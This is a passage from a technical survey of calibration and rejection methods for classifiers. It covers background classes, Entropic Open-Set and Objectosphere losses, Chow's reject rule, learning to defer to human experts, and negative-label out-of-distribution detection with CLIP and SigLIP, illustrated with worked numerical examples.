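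They tested the method on 579,184 wildlife photographs with labels for only 100 species, so that 98.3% of the images were background. After the split, no background group held more than 4.5% of the images. The results are in average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank images of each species above the rest, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a background class | 36.0 |
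| Constant background score | 41.1 |
| Splitting the background | 46.0 |
| Both | 47.2 |

With only one labelled species and 99.98% background, average precision rose from 10.6 to 52.9. The test background had the same mix of species as the training background, so the gains were measured on a varied background that the network had already seen.

### The Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses

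Dhamija and colleagues also trained on background images but gave them no class of their own. Their Entropic Open-Set loss teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the $C$ known classes whenever it sees background:

$$J_E(x)=\begin{cases}-\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is background}\end{cases}$$

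The second line is smallest when every $S_c$ equals $1/C$. A threshold on the top probability can then reject the image.

This changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that, among training images that look like $x$, a share $b$ is background and a share $\pi_c$ belongs to class $c$. The average loss is lowest at

$$S_c(x)=\pi_c+\frac{b}{C}$$

If an image is 90% likely to be background and 10% likely to be a 7, a calibrated classifier with a background class would give the 7 a probability of 0.10. The Entropic Open-Set loss instead trains the classifier to give the 7 a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine digits 0.09. The excess is larger when there are fewer known classes. With three, an image that is certainly background gets 0.33 for each, the same floor that limited temperature scaling in the three-harm monitor.

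The Objectosphere loss adds a term for the feature vector $F(x)$, from which the last layer computes the logits:

$$J_R=J_E+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class}\\[4pt] \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is background}\end{cases}$$

Dhamija and colleagues had seen that unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, and they wanted to increase the difference. The new term shrinks the vectors of background images towards zero and penalises known images whose vectors are shorter than $\xi$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. If the last layer has no bias terms, a zero vector makes all the logits zero and all the probabilities equal. The Entropic Open-Set loss can also reach equal logits with a long vector at right angles to every class's weights, and a small disturbance could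 then make the network confident. Under the Objectosphere loss, the zero vector is the only minimum for a background image.

### How the background class did on unfamiliar images

The 2018 experiments used two networks. A small one learned the MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as background. A larger one, ResNet-18, learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its background was half the categories of the related set CIFAR-100. All the unknown images used for testing came from outside the training background. The table shows the correct classification rate when the network wrongly accepted 1% of the unknown images as a known class.

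| Known classes | Unknown images | Threshold only | Background class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Letters in varied typefaces | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
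| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The background class beat the plain threshold in every test, but the size of the gain varied widely. The gain was very large when the unknowns were written characters, similar to the letters used as background in training. It was two points when a network trained with assorted photographs as background was tested on house numbers. In that test, the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than training without a background. Multiplying the Objectosphere scores by the length of the feature vector raised the last two results to 43.3% and 54.5%, though the product is no longer a probability.

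Training the digit network with letters as background images also prepared it for photographs, but training it with photographs did not prepare it for letters. Dhamija and colleagues attributed this to letters sharing many features with digits, which makes them harder training examples.

A larger study shows the limit more clearly. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, trained ResNet-50 networks on three divisions of ImageNet, first published in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022). They tested each network on new photographs of the background classes from training, and separately on classes it had never seen. These are the correct classification rates when 10% of the unknown images got through:

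| Known classes | Unknown images in the test | Threshold only | Background class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Seen in training: other four-legged animals | 44.1% | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Dogs | Unseen: devices, vehicles, food | 55.0% | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Some hunting dogs | Seen in training: other hunting dogs | 33.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| Some hunting dogs | Unseen: other four-legged animals | 44.0% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
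| Mixed categories | Seen in training: similar categories | 43.3% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Mixed categories | Unseen: similar categories | 54.0% | 54.9% | 56.8% |

The background class gained 12 to 18 points on the kinds of image it had trained on. On unseen kinds, it gained at most one point and lost four in the middle case. It had learned to recognise particular things that were not on the list, rather than unlisted things in general.

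The Entropic Open-Set loss may owe part of its lead to the set-up. Bisgin and colleagues gave each background image full weight when training with this loss, but less weight when training the background class, to stop that class from dominating. OpenMax, applied to the networks trained only on known classes, raised the rate from 55.0% to 61.6% when the known classes were dogs and the unknowns were devices, vehicles and food. In the mixed division, where the unknowns resembled the known classes, it raised the rate only from 54.0% to 54.6%.

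### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No remedy has prevailed since then, and thresholds are still the standard baseline. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo et al., 2025) describes them as useful but incomplete, because a poorly calibrated network stays overconfident on unfamiliar images.

Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, compared a threshold, a background class and the Entropic Open-Set loss on five video datasets. Their networks saw one or five example videos of each of five actions, then labelled or rejected new videos. They measured rejection with AUROC, the chance that a known video scores higher than an unknown one; guessing gives 50%. The background class had inconsistent effects. With five examples per action, it raised the SAFSAR network's AUROC from 71.5% to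 75.8% on diving videos, but lowered it from 98.0% to 81.9% on UCF101, a collection of everyday actions. It also reduced the STRM network's accuracy on the known actions of one dataset from 65% to 43%.

Berti and colleagues suspect that on the easier datasets, the model with a background class memorised the scenery of the leftover training videos. The Entropic Open-Set loss had smaller and more consistent effects. The best method overall was a separate small network that compares each new video with the closest known action and predicts whether they match.

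Sigmoids allow every known class to score low, even without a background class. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested this approach by retraining the last layer of existing networks with sigmoids and no background images. They used pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. For a CIFAR-10 network, the change raised AUROC from 77.9% to 80.6% on house numbers and from 77.6% to 78.4% on CIFAR-100, but lowered accuracy on the known classes by 0.25 points. For an ImageNet network facing similar-looking unknown objects, AUROC rose from 43.5% to 46.0%, still worse than guessing, while accuracy fell from 18.2% to 15.1%. The gains were larger for networks that kept updating themselves on the test images. With one such method, Tent, AUROC on house numbers rose from 70.0% to 83.0%. Even with sigmoids, a network still has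 to produce low logits for unknown images, and the retraining included no unknown images.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease recognition, compares an explicit unknown class with sigmoid training and with uniform targets like those of the Entropic Open-Set loss. It treats the explicit class as a rough upper bound on achievable performance, because the method assumes that developers can collect and label the unknowns in advance. It seems right to read the earlier results the same way.

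*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with uniform targets to an ordinary one. The uniform targets improved the rejection of most unknown classes, but cut accuracy by more than ten points on known classes whose images looked different from the training images. A network trained to give uncertain predictions for unusual images can also give them for an unusual image of a cat. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform targets also push the network's predictions for the known classes closer together, and replaces these targets with softened versions of the network's own predictions. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) returns to splitting the background into several unknown classes, and estimates from the data how many are needed before training them.

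### Calibration of the background probability

Most of these comparisons measure separation rather than calibration, but some results bear on calibration indirectly. Berti and colleagues also reported accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, on tests with equal numbers of known and unknown videos. With a plain softmax, STRM had an AUROC of 86.8% on UCF101 but accepted or rejected only 51.2% of the videos correctly, because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for scores that otherwise ranked the videos well. The Entropic Open-Set loss raised this accuracy to 75.7%, while the background class reached only 63.2% despite a higher AUROC of 93.4%. In the ImageNet study, Bisgin and colleagues found that nearly all probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and that even with a background class a few unseen images scored close to 1 for a known class.

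Class weights can distort a background probability further. Bisgin and colleagues weighted each class in inverse proportion to its number of images. Suppose each known class has 1,000 images and the background has 50,000. Each background image then counts one-fiftieth as much as an image of a known class, and an image equally likely to be a beagle or background would get 0.98 for beagle and 0.02 for background. Adding $\log 50$, about 3.9, to the background logit would undo the effect of the weighting.

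Bisgin and colleagues did not use the background probability to reject images. They argued that it adds no information, since a high value already lowers the other probabilities. That is true if the system only has to accept or reject its top label, but anyone who wants to know whether an image shows any known class needs a calibrated background probability. For example, if an image gets 0.45 for wolfhound, 0.45 for deerhound and 0.10 for background, a threshold of 0.5 on the top label rejects it, although it is 90% likely to show a known class.

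*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) does address calibration. It scores the risk that a decision to accept or reject is wrong, and can optionally convert that score into an estimated probability of error. Object detectors that give no background probability are a harder case. RT-DETR is one example, because its softmax covers only object classes. Penquitt and colleagues set its background probability to zero, in keeping with the model's design.

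*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) measured how well two detectors' scores could serve as probabilities that an image region is empty. For regions of one size, the expected calibration error was 0.99, close to the worst possible value. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling, which can also add a constant, reduced it to 0.002. On regions of other sizes, the same correction did about as badly as no correction.

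## Classifiers trained with an extra class for deferring

A classifier can pass an input to a person instead of labelling it when its confidence is low. C. K. Chow gave a rule for when to do this in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the tradeoff between errors and rejections under the best such rule.

### Chow's rule

The classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$, it should abstain when

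$$1-\max_i p_i>c$$

Suppose a mislabelled message costs a website 10 dollars and a moderator's review costs 2, so $c$ is 0.2. If the top label has a probability of 0.75, acting on it has an expected cost of 2.50 dollars, so review is cheaper. At 0.85 the expected cost is 1.50 dollars, so the website should act on the label. The two options cost the same at 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that above 0.8 the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

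By the same reasoning, a confident prediction can need review when errors have unequal costs. Suppose missing a threat costs $50 and hiding a harmless message costs $5. If a message has a 6% chance of being a threat, ignoring it has an expected cost of $3.00 and hiding it has an expected cost of $4.70. Review still costs $2, so a moderator should look at the message even though it is 94% likely to be harmless.

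These calculations are correct only if the probabilities are calibrated. If only 70% of the labels scored 0.85 are right, acting on them costs 3 dollars each on average, so the website should have asked for review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

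Selective prediction, a related approach, limits how often the classifier may abstain instead of penalizing each abstention (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). The classifier's coverage is the share of inputs it labels itself. If the system defers on the 10% of inputs it is least confident about, only the order of the scores matters, so they needn't be calibrated.

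### Unsure which label applies, or sure that none does

The two reasons for rejecting an image also apply to other inputs. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call them ambiguity and novelty in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. The absence of every harm on a monitor's list is different from both. For example, "What time do you open?" contains none of those harms, but it is clear and familiar.

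Here are invented probabilities for two messages, from a monitor with a benign label:

| Message | Violence | Self-harm | Fraud | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a knife and it ends tonight" | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "What time do you open?" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The first message is 96% likely to be harmful, but the monitor's output doesn't show whether the writer means to hurt someone else. The website should hold the message immediately and have a moderator decide whether to call the police or offer crisis support. The second message needs no action.

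Without the benign label, the probabilities for the three harms become 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first message and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 for the second. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 now sends both to a moderator. If most messages are harmless, such as questions about opening hours, moderators would spend most of their time reviewing them.

An extra "defer" class would not fix this, because deferring is an action, and whether it is a good one depends on who receives the message. A benign or background class instead describes the message, and that description can be true or false.

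### A softmax with a deferral output

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss $c$ to abstaining, but the expert who takes over can also be wrong, and more often on some inputs than on others. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely the expert is to be right on each input. Let $\eta_i$ be the true probability of class $i$ for a given input, and let $a$ be the probability that the expert labels that input correctly. If all mistakes have the same loss, the system should defer whenever $a$ is at least as large as the highest $\eta_i$. Chow's rule is the special case in which $a$ equals $1-c$ for every input.

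One could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a simple classifier's limited capacity. In their example, the data contain two groups, no single straight boundary separates the classes in both, and the expert labels the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone probably ends up with a boundary that fits neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

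Mozannar and Sontag therefore train both parts at once, by giving the softmax one more output. With $K$ classes, it has outputs $s_1,\dots,s_K$ and a deferral output $s_\perp$, which together sum to 1. For a training example with true label $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the loss is

$$L=-\log s_y-[m=y]\,\log s_\perp$$

where $[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual penalty for a low probability on the true class. The second pushes the deferral output up on examples that the expert got right. At test time, the system defers if $s_\perp$ is at least as high as every class output.

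To find the best outputs for one input, average the loss over the possible labels and expert answers:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i\log s_i-a\log s_\perp$$

Each output has a weight, $\eta_i$ for a class and $a$ for deferral. At the minimum, the ratio of weight to output must be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a little probability to the output with the higher ratio would reduce the loss. The outputs are therefore proportional to the weights. The class weights sum to 1 and the deferral weight adds $a$, so

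$$s_i=\frac{\eta_i}{1+a},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

This agrees with the optimum in Mozannar and Sontag's proof. With class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert who is right 90% of the time, every weight is divided by 1.9:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the average loss | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Softmax output | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Output divided by $1-s_\perp$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

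The system defers, which is correct because 0.9 is greater than 0.7. But 0.368 is a poor estimate of the probability of class 1, and it changes with the expert's accuracy. If the expert were right only 20% of the time, the same class would get 0.583.

The cause is the one that Ullah and Zhang described for multi-label training. "The label is class 1" and "the expert is right" can both be true, and a softmax makes them compete. The last row of the table undoes the damage by dividing by $1-s_\perp$, the same step that removed the benign label from the hand-worked monitor. There, the benign output was itself the probability of something. Here, 0.474 is not the probability of any event, and it becomes the expert's accuracy only after the division:

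$$a=\frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp}$$

A perfect expert corresponds to a deferral output of exactly 0.5. The softmax allows a trained network to output more than that, and an output of 0.6 gives an estimated expert accuracy of 1.5. Small errors are enough to push the estimate above 1. If the 0.474 in the example rises to 0.52, the estimated accuracy rises from 0.90 to 1.08.

### Replacing the softmax with sigmoids

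In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those estimates at 1, the expected calibration error was 7.58%.

Their alternative gives every output its own sigmoid. Each class output estimates the probability that the image belongs to that class, and the deferral output estimates the probability that the expert is right. In the example, the optimal outputs are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In the CIFAR-10 test, this one-vs-all method reduced the calibration error to 3.01%. However, the class outputs of a real network need not sum to 1, so Verma and Nalisnick use only the highest one as a probability.

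They also tested using the raw softmax deferral output as the expert's accuracy. With an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the error was 37.15%, compared with 3.32% after the division and 1.68% for one-vs-all. Most of the 37.15% is expected. At the optimum, the raw output would be 0.5 for images on which the expert is certain to be right, which alone gives an average gap of 35 points across all images.

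One-vs-all also had a large advantage on photographs of skin lesions, where the "expert" was a second network with access to patient data. The distance between the estimated and true distributions of the expert's error was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for the softmax, so one-vs-all would have given someone deciding whether to trust a referral a much better idea of the risk. The overall accuracy of the one-vs-all systems was similar to or higher than that of the best alternatives.

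### Keeping a modified softmax

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, replied that the softmax was not the cause. They proved that estimates above 1 are possible with any loss of this general form that treats the deferral output as interchangeable with a class, including some losses built from sigmoids. Capping the estimates at 1 doesn't help much, because 1 is still far too high for an expert who is right 75% of the time.

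Their version applies an ordinary softmax to the class logits $u_1,\dots,u_K$ alone, so the class probabilities sum to 1 without the deferral output. The expert's accuracy is

$$\hat a=\frac{e^{u_\perp}}{e^{u_\perp}+\sum_{i\ne \text{top}}e^{u_i}}$$

where "top" is the class with the highest logit. In effect, the deferral logit takes the top class's place in the softmax. The result can't exceed 1, and it is higher than the top class's probability exactly when the deferral logit is higher than the top class's logit. In the running example, exponentials of 0.7 and 0.3 for the classes and 2.7 for deferral give 0.7, 0.3 and 2.7/3.0 = 0.9.

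The table compares the three methods. In the CIFAR-100 rows, the simulated expert labels 60 of the 100 classes correctly and guesses on the rest. The other experts are based on human annotations.

| Task | Calibration error: original softmax | One-vs-all | Modified softmax | Coverage: original softmax | One-vs-all | Modified softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, expert 94% right on known classes | 11.1% | 7.3% | 6.0% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
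| CIFAR-100, expert 75% right on known classes | 18.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 60% | 80% | 93% |
| Hate speech | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 6.6% | 0.95% | 0.94% | 41% | 93% | 94% |
| ImageNet-16H, noisy photographs | 22.9% | 11.6% | 8.1% | 26% | 22% | 39% |

Both repaired methods are clearly better calibrated than the original softmax, and the difference between them is mostly small. One-vs-all had a slightly lower calibration error when the 94% expert knew only 20 classes (4.4% against 4.6%). Cao and colleagues' explanation seems incomplete, because a sigmoid version they tested can still produce estimates above 1, yet its calibration error with the 75% expert was 7.5%, much closer to the repaired methods than to the original softmax.

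The coverage figures matter where experts are scarce. In the first row, the original softmax deferred 60% of the images and the modified one deferred 15%, with almost the same overall error of about 19%. When Cao and colleagues limited deferral to 10% of the images, the error rose to 59% for the original softmax and 23% for the modified one.

### Several experts, and experts who tire

Adding experts shrinks the class outputs further. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with one deferral output per expert, the original loss divides every class probability by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Three experts who are each right 90% of the time reduce the class outputs in the example to 0.189 and 0.081. The gap between them falls from 0.21 to 0.11, which makes the right class harder to learn.

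Liu and colleagues added simulated specialists in different dog breeds to an ImageNet classifier. The best possible system can't get worse when it gains an expert, but going from 4 experts to 20 raised the error from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest logit for each example. This keeps the divisor at 2 or below, and the softmax version's error fell slightly over the same increase in experts, from 42.1% to 41.3%. On MiceBone, a dataset with real human experts, going from two experts to eight raised the ordinary softmax's error from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%.

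In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object that PiCCE pushes down the logits of all the other correct experts. In a test they designed to expose this, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on inputs where other experts were also correct, while their own method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. They also disagree with Liu and colleagues, who attribute the decline of one-vs-all to the sum of expert accuracies. Montreuil and colleagues point out that one-vs-all outputs train independently, and attribute the decline instead to the separate class sigmoids, which need not form a proper distribution.

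Their solution uses a softmax for the classes and a sigmoid for each expert, with no shared logits. The modified softmax of Cao and colleagues has the same optimum, but its accuracy estimate includes the class logits, so training on the experts' answers also disturbs those logits. On CIFAR-10, the modified softmax's overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 78.3% as the number of near-duplicate experts grew from 8 to 32. The separated version stayed at about 92%, one point above the classifier alone. These results don't measure how well calibrated each expert's estimate is.

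An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral output trained on the whole morning could be right on average but too low early and too high later. Mou and colleagues kept the original softmax loss but let the deferral output depend on whether the expert was right on recent cases. With simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, this made the combined system more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. In use, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so its record goes out of date when it stops deferring.

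## Zero-shot image classifiers and added negative labels

The image networks described so far chose among classes that were fixed during training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets the user write the label set at run time. It learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. One of its networks turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training made the embeddings of matching images and texts similar.

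To classify a photograph, software writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between that sentence's embedding and the image's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The probabilities, as Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, set out, are then

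$$p_i=\frac{e^{100\,s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

The factor of 100 (a temperature of 0.01) is there because the similarities differ so little. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2024) gives typical values of 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a pair that doesn't match.

If a photo of a tree has similarities of 0.22 with "bird", 0.20 with "dog" and 0.19 with "cat", the softmax gives "bird" 0.84, "dog" 0.11 and "cat" 0.04. CLIP processes each label separately, so the labels affect each other only through the softmax denominator, but that is enough to give a weak match a high probability.

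Levine and colleagues found that CLIP's calibration varied widely between versions. They tested each version on three datasets, using labels that covered every image. A version trained on 400 million images had an average ECE of 6.3%, while a ResNet-50 version trained on 15 million had 26.7%. One temperature per version, fitted on ImageNet, reduced these errors to 2.2% and 7.6%. Each version's best temperature, about 1.35 for one and 1.55 for another, hardly changed between datasets with 10 classes and datasets with 1,000. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that calibration depends strongly on the training data, and that CLIP is not consistently better calibrated than other models.

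A temperature fitted this way calibrates the choice among the listed labels when one of them is right. It helps little with the tree image, where dividing the logits by 1.55 lowers the probability of "bird" only from 0.84 to 0.70, and no temperature can lower it below a third.

### SigLIP and its sigmoids

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduced SigLIP in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. It keeps CLIP's two-network design, but where CLIP is trained with a softmax to pick the right text for each image from a large batch, SigLIP is trained to judge separately whether each image-text pair matches. The probability of a match is $\sigma(t\,s+b)$, where the scale $t$ and the bias $b$ are learned and shared by all pairs.

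In a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, each image has one matching text and 32,767 non-matching ones. Zhai and colleagues therefore started $b$ at −10, which gives an unrelated pair a match probability of about 1 in 22,000. Otherwise, the first training steps would mostly have gone into correcting for the many non-matching pairs.

This also means that a SigLIP score is, at best, calibrated for a text drawn at random from such a batch. If a user has ten labels and exactly one is true of each photo, a tenth of the photo-label pairs match. If nothing else differed, the log-odds of every score would have to rise by $\log 32767-\log 9$, or 8.2, and a score of 0.001 would become 0.78.

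Sigmoids can give every label a low score for the tree, but *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people usually classify with SigLIP by putting its scores through a softmax over the labels. The bias then cancels because it is the same for every label, and the probabilities for the tree again sum to 1.

Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, compared the calibration of SigLIP with that of two CLIP-type models, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2. They tested only 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking or running. They write that a single temperature brought the confidence of the CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but helped SigLIP less. They attribute this to SigLIP's training, in which labels do not compete. They give no calibration error for any model.

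Another explanation is SigLIP's low accuracy. With three wordings of the labels, it was right on 36.5%, 31.6% and 31.2% of the photos, about the same as guessing. A three-label softmax always gives its top label a confidence of at least 33.3%, so for the last two wordings no temperature could have brought the average confidence down to the accuracy.

In a broader comparison, however, a SigLIP model was better calibrated than an OpenCLIP model. Their average ECEs were 3.8% and 6.2% across the seven datasets that Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) used in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*. The two models also differed in their image networks and training data, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the sigmoids.

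### Maximum Concept Matching

The plain remedy for unlisted images is again a threshold on the top probability. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, showed that it works much better with CLIP if the temperature is high. Their score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

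with a default temperature $\tau$ of 1, a hundred times CLIP's usual value. At a low temperature, the score depends mostly on the gap between the best label and the runner-up. At a high one, it depends on the gap between the best label and the average of all the labels.

The difference matters when two listed labels are nearly synonymous. Here are two photos with invented similarities to 1,000 labels:

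| Photo | Similarities | Score at $\tau=0.01$ | Score at $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky (listed) | 0.30 for "husky" and "malamute", 0.15 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.00116 |
| Something unlisted | 0.30 for one label, 0.20 for the rest | 0.96 | 0.00111 |

At the usual temperature, the husky looks more like an unknown than the unlisted object does, because two labels split the husky's probability. At a temperature of 1, the unlisted object correctly looks more like an unknown. A threshold on the raw similarity would not separate the photos, since both have a maximum of 0.30.

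Ming and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They assumed that an unknown image is about equally similar to all the labels except the best match, as they had observed with CLIP. Under this assumption, thresholding the softmax score above a certain temperature accepts no more unknown images than thresholding the raw similarity.

One test of MCM used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known labels and images from four other collections as the unknowns. The AUROC, the chance that a known image scores higher than an unknown one, was 90.8% for a base-size CLIP and 91.5% for a large one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known images, the base-size model also accepted 43% of the unknown images, and the large one accepted 38%.

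MCM needed only the class names. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised the large model's accuracy on known images from 73.3% to 84.1%, but the retrained model's top softmax probability had an AUROC of only 85.7%. A score computed from its logits had an AUROC of 93.5%.

### Adding labels for what is absent

MCM detects an unknown image only by how poorly it matches the known labels. Other methods add labels that an unknown image might match well. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gave CLIP candidate labels for the unknown classes. *COOkeD* (2025) points out that knowing all these classes in advance can be considered an unfair advantage.

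NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces this knowledge with a large vocabulary:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary database.
2. Compute the similarity of each word's text embedding to that of every known label.
3. Keep the 10,000 words furthest from the known labels. The distance that counts is the 5th percentile of a word's distances, so a word is dropped if it is close to more than a few known labels, but one odd label can't disqualify it.
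4. For a new image, compute the share of the softmax that goes to the known labels.

With $K$ known labels, $M$ negative labels and similarities $\tilde s_j$ to the negative ones, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is 0.01. The table adds three negative labels to the tree example.

| Label | Similarity | Probability with three labels | Probability with six labels |
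|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.22 | 0.844 | 0.018 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Cat | 0.19 | 0.042 | 0.001 |
| Forest (negative) | 0.26 | not listed | 0.979 |
| Bridge (negative) | 0.17 | not listed | 0.000 |
| Soup (negative) | 0.14 | not listed | 0.000 |

The known labels' total share falls from 1 to 0.021, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to "forest". "Bird" is still 7.4 times as probable as "dog". For a clear photo of a bird, with similarities of 0.30 for "bird" and 0.21 for "forest", the known labels would lose almost none of their share.

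Together, the negative labels act as a catch-all class whose logit is $\log\sum_j e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}$. This logit corresponds to the benign logit in the hand-worked monitor, but it is built from specific words instead of learned from examples. Because the score sums over all the known labels, an image of a husky that also resembles a malamute is still accepted.

On the ImageNet test, NegLabel's AUROC was 94.2%. When it accepted 95% of the known images, it also accepted 25% of the unknown ones. That share varied by collection, and was 2% for the nature photographs from iNaturalist and 44% for the textures.

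Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a long list by counting matches. Suppose a known image matches any given negative label 1% of the time and an unknown image 2% of the time. With 100 labels, the average counts are 1 and 2, so chance can easily reverse the order for a given pair of images. With 10,000 independent labels, the averages are 100 and 200, with typical deviations of 10 and 14. But real labels overlap in meaning, and a longer list has to include words closer to the known classes. Going from 1,000 negative labels to 10,000 raised AUROC from 91.6% to 94.2%, but 50,000 lowered it to 92.7%. Choosing 10,000 words at random gave 92.0%.

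The number of negative labels also changes what the score means. For example, an unclear photo of a bird might have a similarity of 0.25 to "bird" and 0.15 to every negative label. If the other known labels contribute almost nothing, a single softmax with 10,000 negative labels gives a score of 0.69, and one with 50,000 gives 0.31. Jiang and colleagues split their 10,000 labels into 100 groups, score the image against each group and average the results, which raised AUROC by half a point. For the bird photo, this method gives 0.995. None of these scores can be treated as the probability that the photo shows a listed class, because each depends on how many irrelevant labels are in the softmax.

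Among newer methods, *NegRefine* (2025) refines NegLabel's list of negative labels, and *COOkeD* uses no negative labels. *COOkeD* combines CLIP with classifiers trained on the known classes, so it is not purely zero-shot.

### Prompts that mean "not this class"

Another approach is to give each known label its own negation, but ordinary CLIP handles negation badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* that CLIP could not reliably match a picture of a dog with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo without a cat" rather than with the opposite statements.

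CLIPN adds a second text network for "no" sentences and trains it on about three million captioned images, keeping the image network fixed. One training term rewards each image for matching the "no" versions of other images' captions well and the "no" version of its own caption poorly. A second term pushes each caption's embedding away from that of its "no" version.

At run time, CLIPN computes a probability $n_i$ that label $i$ does not apply, using a two-way softmax between the ordinary sentence and the "no" sentence. It then combines these with the ordinary softmax probabilities $p_i$ to get a probability for an unknown class:

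$$p_{\text{unknown}}=1-\sum_i(1-n_i)\,p_i$$

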